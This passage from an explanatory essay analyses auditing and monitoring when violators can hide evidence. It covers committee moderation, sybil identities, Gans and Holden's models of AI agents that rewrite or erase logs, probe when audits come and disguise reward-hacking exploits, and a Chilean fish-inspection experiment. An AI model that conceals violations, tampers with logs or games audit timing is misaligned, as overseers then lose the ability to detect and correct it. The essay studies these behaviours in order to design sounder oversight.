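A follow-up paper, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), drops the assumption that monitors always recognise a violation. It is about sites such as Wikipedia, where people can reasonably disagree about what breaks the rules. A random committee votes on each submission. A member who votes against the majority pays the submitter a token, and a member who joins a majority for rejection receives a reward from the submitter. Members who vote without checking the submission lose tokens on average. If each member is wrong one time in ten, a committee of ten reaches the wrong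 verdict less than once in 2,000 submissions. Asking five members first, and the other five only if fewer than four agree, reduces the average number of members needed per submission to about 5.5.

In this equilibrium nobody violates the norm deliberately. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility proof because agents here sometimes misjudge their own submissions, so even agents that try to comply give the monitors something to find. The operator cannot make undetected violations as rare as it likes by adding committee members, because each extra member has to spend effort, and at some point the committee's total effort outweighs the value of the submission.

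The error calculation treats members' mistakes as independent and rare, but a well-disguised violation can fool many members at once. If it misleads each of them 60% of the time, the majority is usually wrong, and enlarging the committee makes a wrong majority more likely. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that malicious agents may know which submissions are hard to judge, but expect this only to make the equations messier. That seems right for borderline cases that most members still recognise, but not for content built to fool most of them.

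### Accomplices and new identities

An agent can also escape detection if its monitor is an accomplice. Agents sign their posts, so a monitor can recognize a friend's post and approve it despite a violation. In a system of 1,000 agents, a member of a coalition of 50 draws an accomplice as monitor about 4.9% of the time. That is too often if the operator tolerates a violation rate of only 1%, so in the 2018 version of the mechanism, Alechina and colleagues would have several monitors check each post and require all of them to approve it. With three monitors, all three are accomplices for about one in 9,000 of the member's posts. In ordinary scrip systems, where agents trade services and have no violations to hide, collusion tends to be a net benefit, according to *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012).

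Agents gain little by changing identity under this design, because there are no fines to escape and new agents start with no tokens. A new agent cannot post until it has earned a token by monitoring or happened to receive another agent's fee. If newcomers started with tokens, an agent could spend them, leave, and return under a new name to get more. This is one form of sybil attack, in which a single owner uses several identities. The rule also burdens honest newcomers, who may have to monitor before they can post.

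Sanctions also deter less when agents can easily replace their identities. The sanction of 40 in the inspection game assumes that the agent cannot escape it. If the agent loses only 12 by replacing its identity, the effective sanction is 12, and the checking rate needed to offset a gain of 10 rises from 1/4 to 5/6. The committee design has a milder version of this problem, because a monitor that falls into debt may leave and register again. Alechina and colleagues expect this to be very rare, since monitors gain tokens on average.

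Starting newcomers with nothing does not stop an owner from running many identities. Registration takes only a message, and a new identity holds fewer than k tokens, so it can volunteer as a monitor immediately. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) points out that extra identities improve an owner's chance of being selected for paid work, and that the threat depends heavily on what they cost. In a monitoring system, extra identities also let the owner approve its own violations. If 600 honest agents volunteer and the owner adds 600 identities, the owner controls half the volunteers and fills every seat on a three-monitor panel one time in eight. The calculation for a coalition of 50 assumed a fixed size, but a violator can make its coalition larger when identities are free.

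## Random audits of an agent that can hide evidence

Suppose an auditor, like von Stengel's inspector, commits to checking a fixed share of actions. The agent knows the odds of an audit and cannot change them, but it may be able to change what the auditor finds. A company can shred its files before the auditors arrive, and a software agent can rewrite the record of the commands it ran.

Becker's offenders don't try to hide their violations. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend resources to lower their chance of getting caught. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that legal scholars still focused mainly on how investigators uncover evidence and too little on how violators hide it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply this line of work to AI agents. The developer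 chooses how often to audit the agent and also writes its training objective, the score that training teaches the agent to raise.

### More audits, fewer detections

The agent in Gans and Holden's model chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised action, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history or routing a step through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs.

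Each way of violating has a cost to the agent, c, and a probability d that an audit would detect it. Let p now stand for the probability of an audit, so that a violator's catch rate is p × d. With a gain of g and a sanction of s, a violation earns on average

g − c − p × d × s.

Compliance earns zero. The agent complies if none of its options earns more than that, which requires

p × s ≥ (g − c)/d

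for every option. The expected penalty therefore has to match the largest value of (g − c)/d among everything the agent could do. Gans and Holden call this largest value the deterrence threshold.

Suppose a violation gains the agent 10 and the sanction is 100. Every audit detects an open violation. Hiding the violation carefully reduces the agent's payoff by 4, but then only one audit in five detects it.

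| Audit rate | An open violation earns | A hidden violation earns | What the agent does | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | 5.2 | violates openly | 4% |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | violates and hides | 2% |
| 20% | −10 | 2 | violates and hides | 4% |
| 30% | −20 | 0 | complies | no violations |

An auditor who ignored concealment would choose an audit rate of 10%, because 10% of 100 equals the gain. At that rate the agent still violates but hides the evidence, so the auditor detects half as many violations as at 4% while doing two and a half times as many audits. Anyone who judged the policy by the number of detections would think that violations had halved. The auditor must audit at 20% to detect as many violations as at 4%, and at 30% to stop them.

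Gans and Holden prove the general version. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that continue to violate conceal more and can be caught less often. They can also do more harm to third parties, for example if they hide evidence by tampering with somebody else's computers.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar result from evolutionary theory. In its model, a developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating during training. Concealed cheating then does better than open cheating if it lowers the probability of detection by more than the burden of concealment, measured as a share of the reward. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, concealment is favored as long as its burden is less than half the reward. The shift to concealment can take a long time when concealed cheating starts out rare, so the penalty may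 seem to work at first. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that is not used in training and has different weaknesses. If the training monitor flags less and less cheating while the second monitor keeps flagging as much as before, the agent has probably learned to hide its cheating.

All of this assumes that agents think about detection, and some do. In the experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), about a third of the AI agents that cheated considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught. The others may have learned in training what tends to go unpunished, without reasoning about it.

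### What higher fines do to people and firms

One argument for very large fines is that they cost society little, because somebody else receives the money the offender loses. Malik found that this argument weakens when offenders can pay to avoid detection, because nobody receives what they spend on hiding.

Suppose the audit rate in the example is 10%. The agent violates the norm openly as long as the sanction is below 50. At a sanction of 49, it expects to lose 4.9. At 100, it hides the violation and expects to lose 6, with 4 from hiding and only 2 from the expected sanction. Raising the sanction from 49 to 100 therefore deters only the additional agents who gain between 4.9 and 6 from a violation. Those who gain more still violate the norm, and each now loses 4 by hiding.

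Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that spending on hiding violations is not always a waste, because it also discourages offenders and can replace punishments, such as prison, that are expensive for the state. In the example above, most of the 6 that a violator loses comes from its own efforts to escape. Gans and Holden answer that an AI agent's concealment can hurt third parties, in which case the agent doesn't bear the full loss.

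More frequent audits can even increase violations. Suppose that hiding in the example is instead a one-off investment. The agent can give up 6 to write a program that cleans up its logs, after which an audit detects each of its violations with probability 0.2. It has two opportunities to violate, worth 10 and 3. At an audit rate of 4%, it does best to commit only the larger violation, without hiding it, because the expected sanction of 4 exceeds the gain of 3 from the other. At 8%, it does best to write the program and commit both. With 1,000 such agents, doubling the audit rate raises the number of violations from 1,000 to 2,000, while the expected number detected falls from 40 to 32.

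Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that both heavier punishment and more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can avoid punishment. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, finds that a more repressive policy can lead to both fewer arrests and more crimes. In his model, the maximum fine is still the best one if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how severe they are. The number of crimes may even move closer to the level under an ideal policy, since that level isn't zero in Becker's framework.

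Members of price-fixing cartels hide evidence by using private email accounts, unregistered phones and encrypted messages, keeping their secretaries out of it, and meeting abroad. *When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) models a cartel that chooses how far to raise its price above the competitive level and how much to spend on secrecy. Under a leniency programme, a firm that confesses pays a reduced fine. In the model, higher fines make confessing more attractive relative to staying in the cartel, so the members invest in secrecy to hold it together. This makes detection less likely, so an even higher price becomes profitable.

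This happens if the authorities add the same amount to every fine. If they make the fine rise more steeply with the overcharge, the cartel lowers its price. Without a leniency programme, higher fines always lower the price in the model, because the cartel has to remove its members' temptation to undercut one another. The result is theoretical, and Jensen and colleagues don't estimate how often real cartels respond this way.

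### When the agent can erase the evidence

In the original example, enough auditing deters violations because one audit in five still detects a carefully hidden violation. If the agent can instead erase every trace of a violation by giving up 8 of its payoff, audits detect nothing and d = 0. The violation then earns 10 − 8 = 2 whatever the audit rate and the sanction, so the deterrence threshold is infinite.

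The agent acts openly at audit rates up to 5%, hides carefully at rates from 5% to 20%, and erases all the evidence at higher rates. Raising the sanction moves the agent through the same stages. At an audit rate of 10%, any sanction above 200 makes erasure the agent's best choice, and the catch rate drops to zero.

Even a slight chance of detection makes the threshold finite. If a forgotten backup lets one audit in a hundred detect an erased violation, the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200. A developer who can set the sanction at 20,000 then needs an audit rate of only 1%. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on whether any evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide or alter it.

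*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audit evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account of what it did offers no protection against any adversary. Logs that the provider controls withstand tampering by the agent, but not by the provider. If outside witnesses hold a digital fingerprint of the log, later changes can be detected, but records that were false when entered cannot. Preventing false entries takes secure hardware that certifies what it ran as it produces the record.

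A developer that audits its own agent mainly needs to guard against tampering by that agent, so keeping logs out of its reach may be enough. In the model of *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a credible audit of a record that agents cannot reach is safe. But it is a strong assumption that agents good at breaking into computers cannot reach the record, and if one finds a way in, the others may be able to use it too. A tamper-proof record can also be incomplete, since a log of one server doesn't show what the agent did on another.

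### Sanctions that can grow without limit

Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive concealment, the agent must not be able to learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the developer must be able to make the sanction larger than the loss of the task's reward. Deterring every type matters because agents differ in what they gain from violations and how well they conceal them, and the developer may not know which type it has.

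If those conditions hold, the developer can make audits as rare as it likes by raising the sanction. In the example without erasure, the threshold for the audit rate times the sanction is 30. A sanction of 100 therefore requires auditing 30% of actions, a sanction of 3,000 requires 1%, and a sanction of 30,000 requires 0.1%.

Courts can't rely on arbitrarily large fines, because offenders can pay only what they own, and people who face a small risk of ruin for a mistake will refuse the job or ask for more pay. An AI agent has no wealth to exhaust and can't resign, so its developer can set the penalty in the training objective to any size.

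Many systems don't use this freedom, and a violator forfeits only the reward it was trying to get, which would make the sanction 10 in the example. Even if the developer audited every action, an agent that hid its violation carefully would earn 10 − 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 4, so no audit rate would deter it. Gans and Holden see this cap on the sanction as one of the failures behind the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

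The developer also has to keep to its audit rate. If it adjusts the rate to whatever suits it at the time, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits, as in the inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes this for a model that solves problems and another that audits it.

A large penalty in the objective may not deter the agent because, as Gans and Holden warn, a nominal sanction need not change how the agent ranks its actions. If a developer's instructions tell a model that violations carry a 30,000-point penalty, but nothing in training has connected points to the model's choices, the model may rank its options exactly as before. In that respect it is a sanction-insensitive agent. Putting the penalty into training is more promising, but rare audits are a problem there too, because at one audit per thousand actions, very few training episodes contain a penalty for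 the model to learn from.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, are more doubtful that developers control what an agent wants. They treat the agent's preferences as unknown because these are by-products of training that nobody designs directly. This seems closer to how today's language models come about. Gans and Holden's result is therefore best read as conditional. Developers can make up for rare audits with severe sanctions if they can get the penalty into the agent's actual ranking of actions.

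False accusations weaken severe sanctions too. In Hochberg's model, a fine on top of the lost reward removes concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest work. In one of his examples, the fine had to exceed 8.7 times the reward. A developer can't calculate the required fine from the monitor's flags alone, because it depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

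A developer can also choose how much an AI agent dislikes risk. Suppose the developer picks at random between two evaluators. An honest solution scores 10 with both. An exploit scores 20 with the evaluator used nine times in ten, and 0 with the one that exposes it. The exploit averages 18, so an agent that cares only about averages uses it. A sufficiently cautious agent takes the certain 10. But if the agent can disguise the exploit well enough to score 12 even with the stricter evaluator, after deducting for the effort of disguising it, no amount of caution makes honesty more attractive. Gans and Holden also find that greater caution tends to make agents that still use the exploit conceal more.

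### Finding out when the audit is coming

If the sanction is 30,000 and the auditor checks one action in a thousand, an agent has a strong incentive to find out which action will be checked.

Suppose it can find out beforehand at a cost of k. It then violates openly when no audit is coming and complies when one is, so it never pays the sanction. On average it earns

(1 − p) × g − k.

This is positive unless p is at least 1 − k/g. With g = 10 and k = 3, the developer has to audit at least 70% of actions. The size of the sanction makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. If the agent has to give up 9 instead of 3 to find out, the minimum falls to 10%.

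Gans and Holden conclude that rare, severe audits are the most exposed to reconnaissance. If the audit rate is one in a thousand, an agent that spends resources to check whether it will be audited almost always learns that it can safely violate the norm, whereas at a rate of 70% it usually learns that it has to comply.

The obvious defence is to make the random draw after the agent has acted, as the operator of Alechina and colleagues' website did. A developer who picks one evaluator in advance for a whole series of tasks gives the agents a reason and the time to work out which one it is.

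Agents may also learn the audit rate, like drivers who test a speed camera. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, some detections therefore have to be real and visible, or deterrence wears off. This is hard to achieve with very rare audits because almost no agents see one.

If an auditor investigates suspicious cases instead of drawing at random, each agent's risk also depends on how many others violate. With 100 agents who can each violate openly and an auditor who can investigate three cases a day, a lone violator is certain to be investigated, so nobody wants to go first. If all 100 violate on the same day, each faces a 3% risk, and with a gain of 10 and a sanction of 100, each can expect to profit. To rule this out, the auditor needs the capacity for ten investigations a day, even though it would rarely use all of it.

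### Paying the agent to stop

Besides deterring violations with audits and sanctions, a developer can make compliance more rewarding. Nussim and Tabbach found that improving people's legal opportunities, for example through vocational training, reduces both crime and avoidance, whereas punishment may reduce one and increase the other.

An AI agent's alternative to a violation is often to stop and say that it couldn't do the task. Suppose the task has no legitimate solution, stopping earns nothing, and a detected violation only forfeits the reward. Gans and Holden show that an unauthorised attempt that costs the agent nothing is then at least as good for the agent as stopping, and strictly better unless detection is certain.

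Now let the agent in the example earn 3 for stopping. Each violation has to beat 3 instead of zero.

| Way of violating | Cost | Chance that an audit detects it | Audit rate needed if stopping earns 0 | Audit rate needed if stopping earns 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 0 | 1 | 10% | 7% |
| Careful hiding | 4 | 0.2 | 30% | 15% |
| Erasing the evidence | 8 | 0 | no rate is enough | none |

Erasure still earns 2, but the payment makes stopping worth more, so the agent has no reason to erase anything. No sanction could have achieved this. The payment also halves the audit rate needed to deter careful hiding, from 30% to 15%.

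How well this works depends on how much concealment reduces the agent's payoff. An AI agent that spends an hour doctoring its logs uses the provider's computers, and Gans and Holden point out that this need not reduce the agent's own payoff. If erasing evidence didn't reduce it at all, the agent would have to earn at least 10 for stopping, as much as it gets from the violation.

Rewarding agents for stopping also tempts them to give up too early. To prevent this, Hochberg has the developer check some of the agent's reports that a task cannot be solved, and withhold the reward if a checked report is false. Suppose honest work on a solvable task is worth a net 0.7, concealed cheating averages 0.5, and a report earns 0.6. On a task that is 80% likely to be solvable, honest work averages 0.56, so the agent files a report and collects 0.6. If the developer checks a fifth of reports, the same report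 averages only 0.504, so the agent does better by working honestly. On a task that is only 20% likely to be solvable, a report still averages 0.576, which is more than either honest work or cheating.

This assumes that the developer's checks are always right, but showing that a task has no solution can be harder than solving a task that has one. A simpler remedy, where available, is to repair the flaw that makes cheating possible, so that the agent gains nothing by cheating, whether or not anyone detects it. Hochberg finds that concealment then never benefits the agent. However, developers repair only the flaws they know about, which are the ones their monitors can detect.

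The developer wants to deter violations but also wants agents that have already committed them to confess. At an audit rate of 10%, a violator in the example expects to lose 6 by staying silent, with 4 from hiding the violation and 2 from expected sanctions. It will confess only if the penalty for confessing is below 6, which is too low to deter a violation worth 10. Gans and Holden conclude that leniency cannot achieve both aims in such cases. They propose a separate, scalable sanction for carrying on after a violation, which works only if carrying on without leaving evidence is burdensome enough for the agent.

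### Punishing concealment or making it harder

One response to hidden violations is to punish the hiding itself, which American lawmakers tried after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron just before an official investigation, though the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict because of faulty jury instructions. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which broadened the definitions of obstruction, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission then effectively doubled the sentence for substantial obstruction.

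Sanchirico thinks penalties for hiding evidence do relatively little good, because while they discourage hiding, they also give anyone who hides evidence anyway more reason to conceal having done so. Punishing that second layer of concealment creates a reason for a third, and so on.

In the example, at an audit rate of 10%, the agent faces an extra penalty whenever an audit detects a violation it tried to hide. If the agent can conceal violations only by careful hiding, an extra penalty of 200 reduces the payoff from hiding to zero and the agent complies. If it can also erase the evidence, which lowers its payoff by 8, any extra penalty above 100 makes it switch to erasure. The auditor then detects neither the violation nor the concealment.

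The alternative is to make concealment harder or less effective, which Sanchirico calls the technological approach. His version uses investigations and rules of evidence that exploit the distrust between accomplices and people's limited ability to keep a false story consistent. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim reach the compatible conclusion that regulating avoidance beforehand, for instance by taxing it, reduces avoidance and therefore crime, whereas punishing it afterwards may increase both.

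In the example, if better logging raises the cost of careful hiding from 4 to 8, the audit rate needed to deter it falls from 30% to 10%. If the logging instead leaves the cost at 4 but lets half of all audits detect violations despite the hiding, the required rate is 12%. Neither change addresses erasure. To do that, the developer has to raise the cost of erasing the evidence to at least 10 or keep a copy that the agent can't reach.

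Sanchirico's methods rely partly on human weaknesses, such as poor memory, that a software agent may not share. Keeping records out of an agent's reach doesn't depend on them, so this part of the approach carries over better to AI agents.

A violator can also evade detection by changing the violation instead of hiding the evidence. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a firm that responds to a sanction by redesigning its harmful practice, so the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are capped, the firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning indefinitely.

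Suppose each redesign costs the firm 3, including the eventual fine, and the new version earns 1 a week until the regulator detects it. Redesigning is worth it if detection takes ten weeks, and still worth it if AI monitoring cuts this to five. The regulator then handles twice as many cases, but the public suffers as much harm as before. The firm stops only when detection takes less than three weeks. Jin and colleagues' model has a similar threshold, below which spending more on AI monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm uses AI to make its redesigns cheaper.

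The regulator's staff can also become the bottleneck. If people have to review every case the AI flags, false alarms take up time reviewers need for real violations. Jin and colleagues find that in that case the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

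## Fish vendors in Chile: a field experiment on inspections and evasion

The models above predict that more audits can lead violators to hide their violations instead of stopping. An enforcer can't test this prediction with its own records, because they leave out well-hidden violations. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested it on fish vendors in Chile. Government inspectors visited markets on schedules the researchers drew at random, while shoppers working for the researchers secretly checked what vendors were selling.

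### The ban and the inspections

Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more Pacific hake than any other fish. The government bans catching and selling it in September, when it reproduces. Most of the hake is caught by small boats that leave at night from villages scattered along the coast, so inspectors can hardly monitor them. The national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, therefore wanted to enforce the ban at the outdoor markets where vendors sell the fish.

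A group of vendors typically moves between several markets in a fixed weekly pattern, for example one market on Wednesdays and Sundays and another on Tuesdays and Fridays. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak call such a group a circuit, and their trial in September 2015 covered 106 circuits in five central regions. Inspectors worked in pairs and searched every fish stall in a market. If they found hake, they confiscated it and the vendor owed a fine of US$200, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors did not know that their visits were part of an experiment.

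The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. They planned inspections on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, for 39 of the 83, and on days that changed from week to week for the other 44. A separate draw assigned 34 of the 83 to a high frequency of two inspections a week and the other 49 to a low frequency of one.

Sernapesca also ran a campaign asking consumers to respect the ban, again in places chosen at random. It mailed about 20,000 letters, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters. Some circuits therefore had only inspections, some had only the campaign, some had both, and some had neither.

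The researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers to measure sales. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer, and none knew which circuits were due for inspections. They made about 900 visits to stalls during the month and asked for hake even when none was on display.

The shoppers found that vendors took two precautions against fines. Some kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and said it was frozen fish from August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake in September is also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who told this story. The story was mostly false. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake, and many vendors assured the shoppers it was really fresh.

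### Selling openly, selling with precautions or not selling

Both precautions make the fish harder to sell, since hidden fish attracts fewer customers and buyers prefer fresh hake to frozen. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model a vendor who decides each day whether to sell openly, sell with precautions or not sell at all.

Suppose that a day's hake sales are worth 1 to the vendor, the fine is 18, and precautions cost 0.1. Let p be the probability of an inspection that day. Every inspection of an open seller leads to a fine, so selling openly earns on average

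1 − 18p,

which is positive while p is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. Now suppose that precautions prevent a fine in 70% of inspections. Selling with precautions then earns

1 − 0.1 − 18 × 0.3 × p = 0.9 − 5.4p,

which is positive until p reaches about 16.7%. Sernapesca would have to inspect three times as often to deter this vendor as to deter one who can only sell openly.

| Probability of an inspection | Selling openly earns | Selling with precautions earns | What the vendor does |
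|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.91 | 0.87 | sells openly |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.63 | sells with precautions |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.36 | sells with precautions |
| 20% | −2.60 | −0.18 | does not sell |

So far this is Gans and Holden's deterrence threshold, with a 30% chance that each inspection catches a violation. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak add that the vendor doesn't know at first how often inspectors come or how to get past them, and learns both from the inspections.

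The vendor estimates the inspection rate from how often she has seen inspectors. In some of the paper's simulations, she starts with an estimate of 5%, weighted as if she had seen two inspections in 40 days. If inspectors then come on five of the next ten days, her total becomes seven inspections in 50 days and her estimate rises to 14%. The higher estimate makes her less willing to sell.

Each visit also shows her where inspectors look and which stories they accept. If they rarely open the coolers at the back of the stall, she learns to keep the hake there. With the numbers above, precautions are worth their cost only if they work more than 10% of the time. In the simulations they work about 8% of the time after five inspections, 35% after six and 62% after seven, but never more than 70%. Learning how to hide the fish makes her more willing to sell it, so an extra inspection can either deter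 her or help her evade.

### What the inspections achieved

Before the inspections began, about 43% of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake. Sales then fell in all markets, including the comparison markets, so the estimates below are reductions beyond that fall. They are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, an estimate less than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

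| Treatment | Stalls with fresh hake on display | Stalls with any hake, including hidden and "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 (8.2) | −13.0 (8.9) |
| Consumer campaign only | −13.3 (6.6) | −13.1 (7.4) |
| Inspections and campaign | −17.9 (7.4) | −13.9 (9.4) |
| Inspections on a predictable schedule | | −6.0 (8.3) |
| Inspections on an unpredictable schedule | | −19.2 (9.4) |
| High-frequency inspections | | −7.0 (9.5) |
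| Low-frequency inspections | | −16.2 (9.0) |

Inspections clearly reduced the amount of hake on display, but their effect on total hake sales was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. An agency that judged the inspections only by the hake on display would have overestimated their effect.

Vendors took these precautions in response to the inspections. Once inspections had begun, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected circuit. In circuits assigned to inspections, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold it hidden. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake there used one of the two precautions, and after a fourth inspection almost all of them did. About 4% of vendors in nearby uninspected markets also took precautions, so news of the inspections, and perhaps the tricks as well,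 had spread beyond the inspected vendors.

These estimates compare circuits by their assigned treatment, but Sernapesca did not fully follow the assignments. Its inspectors recorded visits to only 69% of the circuits assigned to inspections and mistakenly visited 22% of the others. Both errors make the two groups more alike, so the estimates probably understate the effect of inspections that take place.

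### Why predictable inspections failed

The inspection schedule made the clearest difference. Unpredictable inspections reduced hake sales by 13 percentage points more than predictable ones, which had no detectable effect. If the schedule didn't matter, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

A circuit's vendors sell in several markets, so a vendor who knows that inspectors always come to one of them on Tuesdays can sell her hake elsewhere on Friday. Vendors seem to have done this. In circuits with more than two markets, vendors in the second half of the month shifted their hake sales to markets and weekdays without inspections, and some didn't set up their stalls where they expected an inspector. With the total number of visits held constant, each additional market that inspectors visited was associated with a further drop of 9 points in hake sales during those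 two weeks. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca chose which markets in a circuit to visit rather than drawing them at random.

In the model, spreading inspections evenly is not always the best strategy. Suppose a circuit has two markets, and experienced vendors stop selling only when the probability of an inspection exceeds 16.7%. If the agency has enough inspectors for the two markets' probabilities to add up to 40%, it can inspect each with a probability of 20% and deter sales in both. If it has only enough for a total of 20%, an even split gives each market 10% and deters nobody in the long run. It would do better to concentrate on one market and give up the other.

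Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran a similar test with drunk-driving checkpoints. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports that checkpoints rotating among three places reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed at the best place had no significant effect, because drivers learned to take another road.

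### Why more frequent inspections did worse, if they did

Twice-weekly inspections reduced hake sales by 7 points and weekly ones by 16. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this difference to vendors learning sooner how to get past inspectors when they saw them more often.

The parameters of their simulation show how this can happen. Suppose a vendor's hake sales are worth 1.3 a day instead of 1. Inspectors come on half of all days under frequent inspection and on three days in ten under infrequent inspection. The table shows a typical month for her under each policy.

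| | Inspections so far | Her estimate of the inspection rate | How often precautions work | Her best way of selling earns | Does she sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14, frequent | 7 | 17% | 62% | 0.05 | yes, with precautions |
| Day 14, infrequent | 4 | 11% | 1% | −0.70 | no |
| Day 28, frequent | 14 | 24% | 70% | −0.07 | no |
| Day 28, infrequent | 8 | 15% | 69% | 0.37 | yes, with precautions |

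After two weeks, the frequently inspected vendor is more worried about inspectors, but she already knows how to deal with them and has gone back to selling. The other vendor has seen too few inspections to learn this. After four weeks, the second vendor is the one selling. The first vendor's precautions can no longer improve, so she learns from further inspections only how common they are. The second vendor has just learned the tricks and still underestimates the risk.

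In the paper's simulation, frequent inspection does worse than less frequent inspection from about period 12 to period 24, and better after that. In the long run every vendor knows the true inspection rate and the best precautions, so a higher rate can only increase deterrence. With sales worth 1, an experienced vendor keeps selling at an inspection rate of 10% and stops at 20%. The advice to inspect less often therefore suits a new programme or a short ban, and only while vendors are still learning.

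The trial's evidence for the frequency effect is much weaker than its evidence on schedules. If frequency made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 7 and 16 points would arise by chance 28% of the time. The gap also shrinks when the researchers count closed stalls as selling no hake. Frequent inspections then reduce sales by 9 points and infrequent ones by 15. More than a third of the circuits assigned to infrequent inspections had no recorded visit, which makes it hard to attribute the whole 16-point reduction to inspections. However, inspectors may have left some visits out of their logbooks.

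Summaries of the trial tend to omit this uncertainty. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, states in *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* that enforcement was more effective when less frequent. The researchers' own brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, states the same. The learning account was also partly developed after the fact. Gonzalez and Mobarak (2015), in *Enforcement and Information Interventions to Protect Chilean Hake Fish*, registered the comparisons of schedule and frequency while the trial was under way, but they did not specify the tests of the learning model in advance.

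In Rajasthan, more frequent drunk-driving checks did not backfire as long as drivers couldn't predict their locations. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, police stations ran checkpoints one, two or three nights a week, and surprise checkpoints prevented more accidents the more often they took place. At fixed checkpoints, higher frequency only reduced the number of drunk drivers police caught per night. A likely reason for the difference from Chile is that drivers have little to learn about a breathalyser except where it will be, while fish vendors can also learn which coolers the inspector opens. If so, frequent checks are risky mainly when agents can discover a check's weaknesses by going through it.

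### Reducing the gain from a violation

The consumer campaign reduced total hake sales by about as much as the inspections did. Vendors in circuits with only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any hake, because they had nothing to fear from customers who disapproved of the sales.

In the model, the campaign lowers the value of a day's sales. If it halves that value from 1 to 0.5, selling with precautions earns 0.4 − 5.4p, and the inspection rate needed to deter an experienced vendor drops from 16.7% to 7.4%. Inspections therefore become more effective even if inspectors learn nothing new about coolers. In the trial, however, adding the campaign to inspections had almost no effect.

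The estimated effect of the campaign depends on which markets count as exposed to it. The researchers counted every market in municipalities where most neighbourhoods received the material, because shoppers often cross neighbourhood boundaries. When they counted only markets in the neighbourhoods that received it, the estimated reduction fell from 13 points to 7, with a standard error of 7.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also estimated what each policy cost per hake saved. The campaign cost $4.98 and inspections cost $6.05 on average. Unpredictable inspections cost $4.51, even though inspectors had to be on call for longer, while predictable ones cost $13.11. Low-frequency inspections cost $4.13 and high-frequency ones $17.79, but these figures depend on the difference between those two groups, which is uncertain.

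The government expanded the campaign starting in 2016. It expected that Sernapesca would have to keep revising the inspections as vendors found new ways around them, but could simply repeat the campaign each year. Sernapesca also made its inspections less predictable, according to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*.

### Measuring what the inspectors missed

Sernapesca's inspectors reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they searched, while mystery shoppers found it about three times as often. From the inspectors' logbooks alone, the agency would have concluded that nearly nine in ten stalls were complying, and it could not have told vendors who had stopped selling illegal hake from those who had started hiding it in coolers.

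The shoppers could not ask how much hake a stall sold without raising suspicion, so the trial measured whether hake was available, not how much was sold. They also had no safe way to observe bribes or threats. A vendor who sold hidden hake only to customers he knew would have deceived them too.

The shoppers' reports were useful partly because nobody acted on them. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say that they never told Sernapesca which vendors or markets the shoppers had found selling hake. If fines had followed the shoppers' visits, vendors would have had a reason to turn strangers away. Hochberg's second monitor, which the developer keeps out of training, depends on the same separation between measurement and enforcement. That separation may not have lasted in Chile. A former fisheries official told J-PAL in 2017 that the agency was using location data from the evaluation to find the least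 compliant markets, although he may have meant the inspectors' own records.

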